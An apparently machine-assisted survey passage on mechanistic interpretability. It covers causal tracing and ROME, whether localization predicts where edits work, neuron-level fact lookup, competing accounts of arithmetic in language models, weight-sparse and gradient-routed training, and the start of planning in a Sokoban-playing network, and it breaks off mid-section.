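Modular addition and induction are each concentrated in a different kind of unit, and researchers could measure the concentration for addition only after choosing the right waves. Other features that the two skills share probably helped researchers more than concentration did.

People have to agree on what an algorithm should do before they can match it to a network, and modular addition and induction are both specified exactly. For any $a$ and $b$ there is one right answer, and for any sequence A B … A, induction predicts B. In-context learning has no exact specification, and two reasonable ways of measuring it led to opposite conclusions about which heads matter.

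An exact specification also lets researchers generate as many clean test inputs as they like. Nanda and colleagues could run their network on every possible pair, so no untested input could contradict their explanation. Researchers can't test every random sequence, but they can always generate new ones and know the correct continuation. In ordinary text, however, a model might predict "Novak" after "Petra" because of induction, because the person is famous or because the sentence calls for a surname, and researchers have to use ablations to separate these causes.

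Finally, both skills have a short algorithm. This let researchers replace parts of the network with formulas, or predict where a head would attend, and quickly see if they were wrong. A short algorithm helps only if someone recognises it. Modular multiplication has one that is almost as short, but it looked like noise to people who had sorted the numbers in the wrong order. A short algorithm may also need only a few heads or directions. In that case, the skill's simplicity would make it both concentrated and easy to explain, without the concentration being what made it easy.

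## Does finding where a skill sits lead to an explanation of how it works?

Researchers fairly quickly found which parts of language models matter most for recalling facts and doing simple arithmetic, but they have been slower to explain what those parts do. In earlier work on induction, the researchers who found the important attention heads could also describe what each one did.

### How causal tracing locates a fact

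Given the words "The Space Needle is in downtown", GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, predicts "Seattle". To find where it recalls this, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, developed a form of activation patching called causal tracing. It uses three runs of the model:

1. In the clean run, the model reads the sentence normally, and the researchers save its activations.
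2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle" before the first layer. The model can no longer tell what the sentence is about and usually gets the answer wrong.
3. In the restored run, they add the noise again but put back one saved activation, at one layer and one token position, and let the model continue from there.

Let $P$, $P_*$ and $P_r$ be the probabilities of the right answer in the clean, corrupted and restored runs. The total effect of the noise is $P - P_*$, and the indirect effect of the restored activation is $P_r - P_*$. A large indirect effect means that restoring this one activation recovers much of the lost probability while the input is still corrupted.

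Over 1,000 statements, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring one activation at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. Activations just before the answer also mattered, as expected, but the earlier site was a new discovery. There, MLP layers had a peak effect of 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLP layers in the middle of the model take in a subject and add what the model has memorised about it, and that attention in later layers copies this information to the end of the sentence.

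They tested the idea by changing facts. Their editing method, ROME, treats the second weight matrix $W$ of an MLP layer as a memory that turns a key vector (the neurons' activity at the subject's name) into a value vector (the layer's output). To move the Space Needle to Paris, they find the subject's key $k_*$, search for a value $v_*$ that makes the model answer "Paris", and replace $W$ with

$$\hat{W} = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*},$$

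where $C$ describes how keys vary in ordinary text. Multiplying $\hat{W}$ by $k_*$ gives exactly $v_*$. For any other key $k$, the output changes in proportion to $k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k$, which is small if the keys have little in common, so most other facts survive. On a standard test, the edited model gave the new answer 99.8% of the time. This looked like good evidence that tracing had found where the model stores facts.

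### Editing a fact in a different layer

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether the place where tracing locates a fact is a good place to change it, using 652 facts stored in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights. The researchers traced each fact through the MLP layers, restoring five neighbouring layers at a time, and used ROME to insert a false answer at each of nine layers in turn. They scored each edit by how much it raised the false answer's probability, as a share of the largest possible rise.

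Tracing located many facts in layers 1–3 or 16–20, but editing layer 6 still changed them. Edits at layer 6 worked slightly less well on facts with stronger tracing effects (correlation −0.13), and at most other layers edit success and tracing effects were almost unrelated. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this to only 94.8%.

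These figures partly reflect how well ROME works. Its average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. However, Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. In those tests, the choice of layer explained only 58.5% of the variance on average, which left more for tracing to explain, but tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points. The relationship was closest in a task designed to resemble tracing, in which the edit had to make the model give the right answer despite noise in the subject's name.

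Looking only at facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers gave nearly identical results, so the failure is not limited to facts spread over many layers.

Hase and colleagues suggest that information builds up across layers, so an edit to one layer can override what others contribute. They write, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Meng and colleagues had already conjectured that any of the middle MLP layers could store any fact, so the result undermines the practice of using tracing to choose a layer more than it undermines their general account. Tracing was still useful for drawing attention to the last token of the subject's name, where ROME works better on average.

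### Edits at random heads

A successful edit may also reveal little about where a behaviour is located. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) starts from a study that seemed to have located truthfulness in 16 of the 1,024 attention heads of Alpaca-7B. That study used probes to find the heads whose activations best distinguished true answers from false ones. Adding a "truthful" direction to the outputs of those heads made the model's answers more truthful. When Wang and Veitch made the same edit to 16 different sets of random heads, the edit worked much less well and often had no noticeable effect.

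They suspected that this comparison was unfair, because the probes and the steering directions came from the same activations. A head that is hard to probe will also yield a noisy steering direction, even if a better edit is possible there. They therefore trained the best edit they could find for each set of heads, using pairs of true and false answers to the same question. In each layer, the edit changes the residual stream $r$ to

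$$r + \langle a, o \rangle \sum_{h \in S} W_h b_h,$$

where $o$ contains the outputs of all the layer's heads, $S$ is the set of chosen heads, and $W_h$ is the matrix through which head $h$ writes to the residual stream. Training sets $a$ and $b_h$.

With these better edits, random sets of heads often did as well as the heads chosen by probing, and both did nearly as well as training with no restriction on heads. Wang and Veitch then tried 24 single heads chosen at random, and five of them worked as well as training the whole model. None of the five had high probing accuracy.

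The edits are less local than they sound. Each edit writes only through the chosen heads, but its strength, $\langle a, o \rangle$, depends on every head in the layer. An edit to a single head can therefore use information about truthfulness from the 31 other heads in its layer. Editing a random head may work mainly because it passes on information that the model computes elsewhere, though this doesn't restore the case for the original 16 heads.

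The heads chosen by probing did keep a small advantage on multiple-choice questions. Those questions measure the probabilities that a model gives to fixed answers, which can differ from what it writes. In the ICLR Blogposts version of the study, Wang and Veitch point out that an edit establishes localization only in the trivial sense that the behaviour can be changed from that place.

### Three senses of "where"

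Where something happens in a model can mean three different things. Probes find where information can be read, ablation and activation patching test where the model uses that information, and editing and steering find where a change takes effect.

The part where a probe can read a value, the part where an edit changes the output, and the part the network needs can all be different, even in a tiny network. Suppose the network's output is $v + c$. Part A writes $v$, part B writes a copy of $v$ in a direction that no later part reads, and part C writes $c$, which is always 0. A probe can read $v$ perfectly from B, and making C write 1 instead of 0 raises every output by 1, but removing either part changes nothing. Only removing A takes $v$ out of the output.

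Hase and colleagues used causal tracing to measure which parts of a model are used, and found almost no connection between the results and the places where edits worked. Causal tracing is a slightly odd measure of use, however, because it shows that a clean activation can repair a damaged run, which doesn't mean that the model needs that activation in a normal one. Wang and Veitch found that the heads where probes could read truthfulness were also a poor guide to the heads where edits worked.

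Someone who correctly identified A as the source of $v$ would still not know how A computes it.

### Inside the lookup of a fact

In late 2023, Neel Nanda and others at Google DeepMind published an attempt to explain, neuron by neuron, how a model looks up a fact. They studied how Pythia-2.8B recalls whether each of about 1,500 athletes plays baseball, basketball or American football.

For athletes whose names have two tokens, the researchers reduced the lookup of the athlete's sport to five MLP layers, which receive the sum of a vector for the first name and a vector for the surname. This simplified model gave the right sport for 86% of a filtered set of athletes. After the five layers, a probe could read the sport from a three-dimensional subspace. These results localized the skill by layer, token position and output subspace, but each of the five layers has about 10,000 neurons.

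The lookup can't treat the first name and surname separately, because Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan both played basketball but someone called Michael Duncan may not. One neuron could detect a full name by computing $\max(0, m + j - 1)$, where $m$ is 1 if the first name is Michael and $j$ is 1 if the surname is Jordan. This gives 1 for Michael Jordan and 0 for anyone who shares only one of his names. The simplest hypothesis was that many neurons independently do something like this, each for several athletes, and output all the facts the model has stored about them.

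Tests counted against the idea that individual neurons simply recognise a name. Blocking communication between the five layers made the model considerably worse, so later layers were using the results of earlier ones. A neuron that simply recognised Michael Jordan's name should also matter for all nine facts tested about him, such as his sport and the year he joined the NBA, but the most important neurons generally differed from fact to fact.

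The third test measured how much of the work of combining the names each neuron did itself. If $E$ is a neuron's average activity, the measure is

$$E(\text{Michael Jordan}) - E(\text{other Jordans}) - E(\text{other Michaels}) + E(\text{neither name}).$$

It is 1 for the name-recognising neuron above and 0 for a neuron that just adds up evidence from the two names. Among neurons that directly affected the answer, the median neuron produced only about 23% of this quantity itself. The rest was already present in its input, because earlier layers had begun to combine the names.

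A second hypothesis was that early layers scramble each name into a vector unlike those of similar names, and later layers look up the scrambled version. Without some such step, a neuron $f$ that adds up its inputs would satisfy

$$f(\text{Michael Jordan}) + f(\text{Tim Duncan}) = f(\text{Michael Duncan}) + f(\text{Tim Jordan}),$$

so if it responded to both basketball players, it would also have to respond to at least one of the made-up names. The outputs of most of the layers did go 60% to 70% of the way towards breaking this equality. But if the early layers only scrambled names, a probe of those layers should predict the sport no better than chance. The probe did better than that, and it improved fairly smoothly from layer to layer. A weaker version of the hypothesis may be true, but the researchers found it extremely hard to test.

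One neuron did have a fairly clear role. It was more active for a random baseball player than for a random athlete from another sport about 89% of the time. Replacing its activity with the average raised the model's loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284. However, it also responded to the word "External" in Wikipedia's "External links" headings, so even this neuron was not purely about baseball.

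The researchers judged that they had mostly failed to explain the mechanism. They think this is because such facts are largely arbitrary. Knowing Tim Duncan's sport doesn't help predict George Brett's, so the network has no general rule to learn, and there may be no meaningful intermediate steps to find. If so, the lookup is hard to explain only partly because it is spread over many neurons, since modular addition is spread out too.

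Later work has explained more of what happens around the lookup. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up The Facts*, found that models complete sentences like "The Colosseum is in the country of" by adding up the outputs of several independent mechanisms. For example, one mechanism might raise the scores of words associated with the Colosseum and another the scores of country names, so that "Italy" gets the highest total. This explains how the contributions combine, but not how MLP layers store the facts. Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts*, studied storage by constructing MLPs that contain chosen facts. They write that it is still unclear how models store facts, and a trained model may not use the method they built.

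### Two explanations of the same arithmetic

Two research groups agree fairly well on where language models do arithmetic but disagree on how. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) and *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) both studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. Both found that a few attention heads copy the numbers to the last token position, where MLP layers in the second half of the model do most of the calculation.

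The two studies also found similar numbers of parts. Nikankin and colleagues reproduced most of Llama 3's performance with only about 200 neurons (1.5%) in each of the later MLP layers. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that 20 of GPT-J's 448 heads had 84% of the effect of all the heads together. The model could still complete 80% of problems when they kept 1% of its neurons and set the rest to their averages.

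This division of labour may explain the ablation results for mathematics heads. Removing five heads from Llama-3.1-8B greatly reduced its accuracy at plain arithmetic. If those heads resemble the ones that copy numbers, removing them disrupted the copying of numbers to the parts of the model that add them, but left those parts intact.

Nikankin and colleagues describe the calculation itself as a "bag of heuristics". They plotted each important neuron's activity on a grid, with one operand along each side, and saw simple patterns, such as activity when the first number was even or when the answer lay between 150 and 180. Many of these neurons also raised the probability of answers that fit their pattern. No single pattern is enough to determine the answer, but a combination can be. For 226 − 68, suppose one neuron raises the probability of answers from 150 to 180, another of answers ending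 in 8, and a third of answers that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. The first two patterns leave 158, 168 and 178, and only 158 also fits the third.

For each of the four basic operations, 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons matched at least one type of rule. Removing all the neurons for one type lowered accuracy from about 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on problems where the rule applied. Accuracy fell less on other problems. For individual problems, removing neurons whose rules applied lowered accuracy much more than removing the same number whose rules did not.

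The account is weaker at predicting mistakes. Nikankin and colleagues expected the model to fail on problems that too few rules covered, but the problems it got wrong had more applicable neurons on average than those it got right. The neurons' total support for the right answer was only slightly lower on the failures. The researchers also defined the rule types themselves after looking at the patterns, and they acknowledge that the model may divide up the task differently.

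Kantamneni and Tegmark propose a more unified method, similar to the clock algorithm for modular addition. They found that the models represent a number $a$ approximately as a weighted combination of $a$ itself and

$$\cos\left(\frac{2\pi a}{T}\right),\ \sin\left(\frac{2\pi a}{T}\right) \quad \text{for } T = 2, 5, 10 \text{ and } 100.$$

The wave with period 2 distinguishes even numbers from odd ones, and the waves with period 10 track the last digit. A line combined with a circle makes a helix, so the researchers call the whole representation a generalised helix. To test it, they gave GPT-J one number, then patched in the fitted helix for another and measured how much the score of the corresponding answer rose. The score rose by 7.21 with the helix, 8.34 with the real activation, and 3.09 with a fit that used powers of $a$ instead of waves.

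According to Kantamneni and Tegmark, GPT-J adds by a "clock" method in which attention heads bring the helices for $a$ and $b$ to the last token, MLP layers 14 to 18 use them to build a helix for $a+b$, and layers 19 to 27 turn this into an answer. They could not isolate how layers 14 to 18 build the new helix. Researchers dispute essentially the same step in the much smaller networks trained on modular addition. The helix for $a+b$ also had less effect in Llama 3.1, which got 98% of the sums right, than in GPT-J and Pythia, which got about 80%. Kantamneni and Tegmark accept that the clock may be only one of several methods that a model combines.

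The two explanations could describe some of the same neurons. If a neuron's input contains $\cos(2\pi(a+b-8)/10)$, the neuron is most active when $a+b$ ends in 8. Kantamneni and Tegmark would call this a wave with period 10, and Nikankin and colleagues would call it a rule about the last digit.

The main disagreement is over whether the model first builds a representation of the sum that later layers share, or reaches the answer by adding up many separate rules. In GPT-J, patching in the helix for $a+b$ restored much of the right answer, which favours a shared representation. But waves in $a+b$ might also fit the combined effect of enough rules about last digits and ranges. Nikankin and colleagues also allow that some neurons pass information to later layers instead of promoting answers directly. Knowing which neurons matter doesn't settle the question, because both explanations were developed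 by studying much the same parts of the model.

### Multiple-choice questions in a larger model

In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023), Tom Lieberum and colleagues tested whether the same tools work on a larger model. They studied how Chinchilla, which has 70 billion weights, picks the letter of the right answer to a multiple-choice question once it has identified that answer. Activation patching and related methods worked well and identified a small set of attention heads and MLP layers that produce the letter.

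The researchers also made progress on understanding what the heads do. They compressed the heads' queries, keys and values into much smaller subspaces without making the heads worse at ordinary multiple-choice questions. The query and key subspaces represented, to some extent, a position in a list, such as "third item".

With ordinary labels, the third option is always C, so a head that picks out the third item behaves the same as one that picks out the letter C. Random labels make it possible to tell them apart. Lieberum and colleagues had located the heads and could describe them well enough for familiar questions, but when they tested their explanation on a wider set of questions that included random labels, it accounted for only part of what the heads did.

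### How location narrows the search

Knowing where a skill sits can still save a lot of work, as it did for arithmetic. Nikankin and colleagues first used patching to rule out most of the attention heads. They then trained probes, which could read the right answer accurately only at the last token, from about layer 16 onwards. The important parts in those layers were all MLPs, so the researchers knew where to look for the neurons that produce the answer. They ranked these neurons by effect, kept 200 per layer, and then plotted and classified them. Had they plotted every neuron in the model, most of the plots would have had nothing to do with arithmetic.

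The researchers at Google DeepMind narrowed their search in a similar way but still did not find an explanation. One difference is that numbers have a natural order. When a neuron responds to a range of sums or to even numbers, its activity forms bands or stripes on a grid of operands, and people can recognise the rule. Athletes' names have no comparable order, so even a neuron that responds to most baseball players produces no pattern that reveals a rule. Modular multiplication looked disorderly until someone sorted the numbers by exponent, but arbitrary facts may have no order that would reveal a pattern.

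## If training forces a skill into fewer parts, does it become easier to explain?

Doing arithmetic and recalling which sport an athlete plays differ in more than how localized they are, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of localization. A more direct test is to train two networks on the same task, one to use few parts and the other to use many, and see whether the first is easier to explain.

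The two networks should also be about equally good at the task and use the same algorithm. Otherwise the compact one might be easier to explain because it does less or uses a simpler algorithm.

### The same algorithm in more or fewer neurons

*Grokking Can Be Steered* comes closest to changing only how concentrated the skill is. Its networks add numbers modulo 31, and those that generalise all use the method of waves and angles described earlier. The networks differ in their learning rule, which determines how each weight changes during training. Under the usual rule, the participation ratio of the neurons' outgoing weights is 154 in a layer of 256 neurons, and 84 neurons are nearly unused.

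Neurons fall out of use because weight decay keeps shrinking their weights. A neuron that gets a strong learning signal can make up for this, but one with a weak signal can't. The researchers therefore gave every neuron a signal of the same size. If $g_j$ is the learning signal for neuron $j$'s incoming weights and $\bar{g}$ is the average size of these signals, the network learns from

$$\tilde{g}_j = \bar{g}\,\frac{g_j}{\|g_j\|}.$$

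This raised the participation ratio to 254, while accuracy on unseen sums fell from 99.8% to 97.6%. A different learning rule, deep feedback control, produced a ratio of 235 without any such adjustment. This rule uses a controller to push the network's output towards the right answer during training.

The distributed networks, trained with deep feedback control, rely on somewhat more frequencies. On average, they needed their 9.3 strongest frequencies to recover 95% of their accuracy, compared with 6.7 for networks trained in the usual way. A full description of a distributed network is therefore a little longer, but it has the same form.

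| | Usual rule | Equal signals | Deep feedback control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participation ratio (of 256 neurons) | 154 | 254 | 235 |
| Variance in answer scores that the cosine formula explains | 57% | 42% | 90% |

The formula fits one of the distributed networks better than it fits the concentrated network, and it fits the other distributed network worse. Deep feedback control produces scores on a different scale, so the 90% may not be strictly comparable. For the other two networks, the fitted formula alone got every unseen sum right. Equal signals also made single neurons more regular. The average share of a neuron's input-weight energy at its strongest frequency rose from 67% to 88%. Someone reading neurons one by one might therefore find this distributed network easier to interpret.

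The researchers didn't measure how much work each explanation takes. But they were able to check the same algorithm in both kinds of network, and nothing in their results suggests that the concentrated kind is much easier to explain.

The experiment also gives a reason to trust circuit size less as a guide to the skill itself. In networks with 2,048 neurons in the layer, a greedy search for the smallest working circuit kept 33 to 98 neurons under the usual rule and 138 to 229 with equal signals. Both kinds of network had 99.8% accuracy before the search. If two models differ in how concentrated a skill is, as Llama and Qwen do for code, the cause may be a detail of their training.

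### Two families of skills in one network

Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, tried to cut a network with several skills down to the parts needed for one. They used parity tasks, in which a network must determine whether the number of ones in a set of bits is odd or even.

The input has six control bits and 18 task bits, with three task bits assigned to each control bit. When one control bit is on, the network must give the parity of its three task bits. When the first three control bits are on together, it must give the parity of all nine of their task bits, and likewise for the last three. This makes two families of skills that share no task bits. Within each family, the combined skill can build on the simple ones. For example, if the three groups contain an odd, an even and an odd number of ones, the total is even.

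Michaud and colleagues tried to keep the first combined skill and delete the second. They removed each neuron in turn to see how much the first skill depended on it, then permanently deleted neurons, starting with the least important. Accuracy fell quickly, but a little more training on the first skill restored it. Even after they had deleted as many neurons as they could while still being able to restore the first skill, they could often recover part of the second. Some neurons mattered for skills in both families, much as universal heads matter for most tasks in a language model.

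The result depended heavily on the random seed. Across five seeds at each of five network widths, deleting neurons removed the second skill cleanly from some networks but not from others. Chance during training therefore partly determines how entangled two skills are, even when the tasks and the network design stay the same.

They then trained the network further on the first combined skill alone, with a group-sparsity penalty that rewards it for using fewer neurons. They added $\lambda R(\theta)$ to the loss, where

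$$R(\theta) = \sum_{g} \sqrt{\sum_{i \in g} \theta_i^2}$$

and each group $g$ contains one neuron's bias and all its incoming and outgoing weights. A neuron with just two weights, 3 and 4, would add 5 to $R$. The penalty pulls on each neuron's weights with the same total force however small they become, so a neuron that contributes too little shrinks to zero. Ordinary weight decay pulls less and less as weights shrink, and so tends to leave small ones behind.

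After this training, Michaud and colleagues could delete more neurons without losing the first skill, but they could no longer recover the second. Because they had trained the network only on the first skill, nothing in the training would have preserved the second. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of concentrating the first skill from the effect of forgetting the second.

It also measures how easy a skill is to remove, not how easy it is to explain. Michaud and colleagues suggest that narrow models may be easier to understand, but they didn't compare how hard the algorithm was to work out before and after applying the penalty.

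They had less success separating skills in a language model. When they deleted parts of Llama-3.2-1B and retrained it on Python code, it performed about the same whether they had deleted the parts that seemed least important for Python or random parts. They conclude that the model doesn't seem to have distinct Python and non-Python neurons, at least none that their method can identify.

### Training with almost every weight at zero

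The strongest evidence that a training constraint can help comes from OpenAI. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. They gradually tightened this limit until only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest models. Each neuron then has only a few connections, which discourages the model from spreading a concept over many neurons.

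For each of 20 simple coding tasks, the researchers searched for the smallest circuit that could do the task when everything outside it was fixed at its average value. The circuits in the sparse model had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in a dense model with the same overall loss.

One circuit decides whether to close a string of text with a single or a double quotation mark:

1. In the first MLP layer, one neuron responds to any opening quotation mark. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
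2. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark.
3. The head copies the second neuron's signal from that position to the end of the string, which raises the score of the matching mark.

The whole circuit has 12 nodes and nine connections. A node is a neuron, one channel of an attention head, or a place where a component reads from or writes to the residual stream. The circuit's four main components have only 41 connections to the rest of the model, so Gao and colleagues think someone could find the circuit without knowing the task in advance.

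Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over the text so far, and the model uses two brackets if the average is high enough. Suppose the signal is 1 at each opening bracket and 0 elsewhere. After ten tokens, a flat list with one opening bracket averages 0.1 and a nested list with two averages 0.2. But after 40 tokens the nested list averages only 0.05, so the explanation predicts that the model will mistake it for a flat one. Gao and colleagues found that the complete model does make this mistake on new inputs with long lists, and so do dense models of similar ability.

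The researchers took about a day to explain each of three circuits by hand. However, they chose those three because they looked simple, and they didn't report trying the same with circuits from a dense model. They mainly compare circuit size, which they call only a proxy for interpretability.

Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability. In a model of fixed size, setting more weights to zero makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. A larger model can improve both, but Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, and a year later Barez and colleagues still describe this as a challenge. Starting from a trained dense model takes less computation. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) rewrites such a model's weights in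 terms of sparse matrices, which also gives smaller circuits for the same fidelity to the model.

### Do the small circuits show what the model does?

A small circuit is useful only if the model works that way. Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, trained similar models on simple stories and mostly reproduced the reduction in circuit size. But the circuit search also succeeded on a nonsense task, which was to follow a male name with "is" and a female name with "when" in places where the model would normally say "he" or "she". It found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time, while the real pronoun task needed about ten nodes. The search can therefore build a new behaviour out of the model's parts as well as find an existing one.

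Some circuits were also wrong explanations of a real behaviour. Drori used sentences like "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", which the model should complete with "him". If the two people always differ in gender, a circuit can succeed by using either name. The full model was right 81% of the time on new sentences where both people had the same gender, so it must usually have used the first name. Many of the circuits were almost always wrong on those sentences because they used the second name.

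Drori blames the search, not the sparse training. He also set removed nodes to zero, while Gao and colleagues replaced them with their average values, which he thinks may give more faithful circuits. The bracket circuit is therefore more convincing than the 16-fold reduction, because a prediction based on it held in the complete model.

Counting connections could also favour sparse models unfairly, because they have fewer connections everywhere. Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, found this in image classifiers after removing 70% or 90% of their weights and retraining them. The circuits for recognising particular classes of image had about a third or a ninth as many weights as before. But the average share of all nodes in a circuit rose slightly, by 0.57 to 0.84 percentage points from about 15%, and the circuits overlapped as much as before, so the computation had not become more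 modular even though the weights had.

This doesn't fully explain the results for language models, because Drori counted nodes and still found smaller circuits in two of three tasks. Zhang also removed weights after training, whereas Gao and colleagues limited them throughout, which gives a model more opportunity to develop a different structure. But Drori and Zhang both found that normalisation, which rescales a transformer's activations, can make circuits look too small. When a search removes most nodes, normalisation amplifies the few that remain. Preventing this made Drori's circuits much larger.

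### Measuring how easily people can describe the parts

Two other studies measured something closer to ease of explanation. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) asked whether a short rule could describe when a single weight matters. They removed a weight, found the places in a text where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write a rule describing those places. For one weight, the rule was that the current word is "import" or "from".

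To test a rule, they removed the weight everywhere and then restored it only where the rule applied. A rule passed if this undid at least 75% of the damage, restoring the weight everywhere else instead undid at most 25%, and the rule covered no more than half of the text. On new text, 15% of the non-zero weights in Gao and colleagues' model had a rule that reliably passed. The share was 9.6% for a sparse model trained by Drori, 1.5% for a dense model with the same architecture, and 0.4% for Pythia-70m.

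The two models from Drori make the fairest pair, although they differ in how well they predict text. The sparse model has about 20 non-zero weights for every 1,000 in the dense one. About two of those 20 have a reliable rule for when they matter, compared with about 15 of the 1,000. The dense model therefore has more weights with a rule, but it also has far more without one, about 985 compared with 18. The rules don't cover what a weight computes.

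*Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) limits neuron activity instead of connections. Each MLP layer has 8,192 neurons, but only the eight most active affect the output for any token. To score a neuron, a language model described what activated it, then used the description to guess which of 20 new texts would also activate it. The guesses were right 86.6% of the time for the sparse model, 60.5% for a dense model with the same loss, and 66.7% for a dense model with the same number of neurons. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

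These results support the idea that sparsity makes parts easier to describe, but "fewer parts" is misleading. The model with eight active neurons has eight times as many neurons per layer as the dense model with the same loss. Gao and colleagues also got better results by making their models wider while keeping the number of non-zero weights fixed. In both cases the model has more neurons, and each computation uses few of them. The benefit may therefore come from reducing superposition. When Korznikov and colleagues trained a dense layer to imitate one of their sparse layers, each dense neuron mixed the roles of about 150 sparse ones.

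Equalising the learning signals in the addition network changed how many neurons took part, but concentration made little difference to how easy the network was to explain. This may be because the neurons were already fairly regular and the algorithm was already known.

### Choosing the parts in advance

Researchers can also decide before training where a skill should go. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, do this by controlling which parts of a network learn from which examples. If a layer has activations $a$ and the researchers choose a mask $m$ for an example, the layer passes on

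$$m \cdot a + (1 - m) \cdot \operatorname{stop}(a),$$

where $\operatorname{stop}(a)$ has the same value as $a$ but blocks the learning signal. The output is just $a$, so the network computes as usual, but where $m$ is 0 the example doesn't change the weights that produced the activation.

Cloud and colleagues trained a network to compress images of handwritten digits into 32 numbers. They routed the digits 0 to 4 to the first 16 numbers and 5 to 9 to the last 16, with a penalty that kept the numbers small. A second network given only the last 16 numbers could reconstruct 5 to 9 but produced almost the same image for every digit from 0 to 4.

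In a language model with 303 million weights, researchers routed the word "California" to a single entry of the residual stream. Related words such as "Sacramento" and "Oregon" also became associated with that entry without being routed there. Adding one number to that entry made the model write about California.

They also used routing to remove knowledge. They sent what a small model learned from stories about forests and trees to extra neurons, then deleted those neurons. This did some damage to the rest of the model, which they repaired with a little further training. When only some of the forest stories had labels, the method worked better than leaving the labelled stories out of training.

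Gradient routing lets researchers choose where a skill sits in a network, then steer or remove it, but it doesn't explain how the chosen neurons represent forests or reconstruct a digit. Cloud and colleagues argue that this control may be enough for safety, since controlling where a dangerous capability sits might not require understanding it.

Other work describes models as more interpretable because they are local, without measuring whether anyone understands them better. Diederich (2025), in *Progressive Localisation in Localist LLMs*, retrained GPT-2 small on one book with a penalty for attending across the boundaries between blocks of text, such as phrases. This limits which words an attention head attends to, but a skill could still use every head.

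The penalty raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by 22.4% when it was equally strong in every layer, but by only 4.0% when it was strong mainly in the last few. With fixed blocks of five tokens, perplexity rose to about 6.6 times its normal value. The 4.0% rise may be small because that version changes the model so little. On a scale from 0 to 1, its attention followed the blocks with a score of 0.194, compared with 0.119 for ordinary GPT-2 and 0.509 for the version with equal penalties. Diederich presents the attention patterns as interpretable but doesn't test whether they help anyone predict or explain what the model does.

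Seet, Bozenhard and Osterman (2026), in *Enhancing AI Interpretability through Localised Architectures*, argue by analogy with decision trees, which use one property of the input for each decision and are easy to follow step by step. They infer that hardware with less communication between its parts would make models easier to interpret, provided that training discourages complicated interactions. They also discuss brains as a difficult case for this view, since brains communicate far more slowly than computer chips and are more localized, but neuroscientists still find them hard to interpret. They suggest that this is because the functions biological neurons compute don't match the kinds people use in mathematical descriptions.

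## How much of planning has been explained?

Researchers have explained one small network's planning in great detail, and parts of how language models plan a rhyme. This is evidence against the idea that spread-out skills are harder to explain, since planning should then be among the hardest. The strength of this evidence depends on what one calls planning.

### A test for planning

A model can write a sensible story by choosing each word well, without looking further ahead. Probes can't rule out that a model is doing this. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, give the example of a model that only ever outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict many of its future tokens, even though the task needs no planning.

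They define latent planning, meaning planning that the model does not write out, by two conditions on an internal representation of some future word or concept:

- Forward planning: the representation causes the model to produce that word or concept later on, beyond the very next token.
- Backward planning: the representation also causes the model to write words that lead up to it.

For example, a model completing "The capital of Texas" may already represent "Austin" at the token "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from outputting "Austin" two tokens later. This meets the first condition but probably fails the second, because the model would output "is" next with or without that representation.

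Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) use a similar test for game-playing networks in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*. They define a plan as a sequence of future actions. In their definition, a network represents a plan causally if a simple model can read the plan from the activations and if editing the activations changes the actions to match. They reserve the word "search" for the more demanding process of producing several plans, evaluating them and picking the best.

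### Pushing boxes

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes around a small walled grid until each one stands on a target. Boxes can't be pulled, so one push into a corner can make the level unsolvable. Taufeeque and colleagues trained a network with 1.29 million weights on levels with four boxes, without giving it a planning procedure. They rewarded it for placing boxes and finishing levels, and gave it a small penalty for each step.

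The network has three layers and runs through them three times before each move. Every layer has 32 channels, and each channel is a grid with one number for each square of the board. A probe could use these numbers to predict, up to 50 steps in advance and with over 90% accuracy, which way a box would leave a given square. Editing the numbers along the probe's directions often changed the push accordingly. Running the network for six extra steps before its first move raised the share of levels it solved by 4.7%, and the plan the probe read out grew longer and more accurate during those steps.

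So the network had a plan, but the probe gave no account of where it came from. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found that account by reading the channels and weights directly. In 59 of the 96 channels, a strong activation on a square stands for a future move from that square, usually in one direction. In a "box down" channel, for instance, it means that a box on that square will get pushed down. They call these path channels. The network fills them in as follows:

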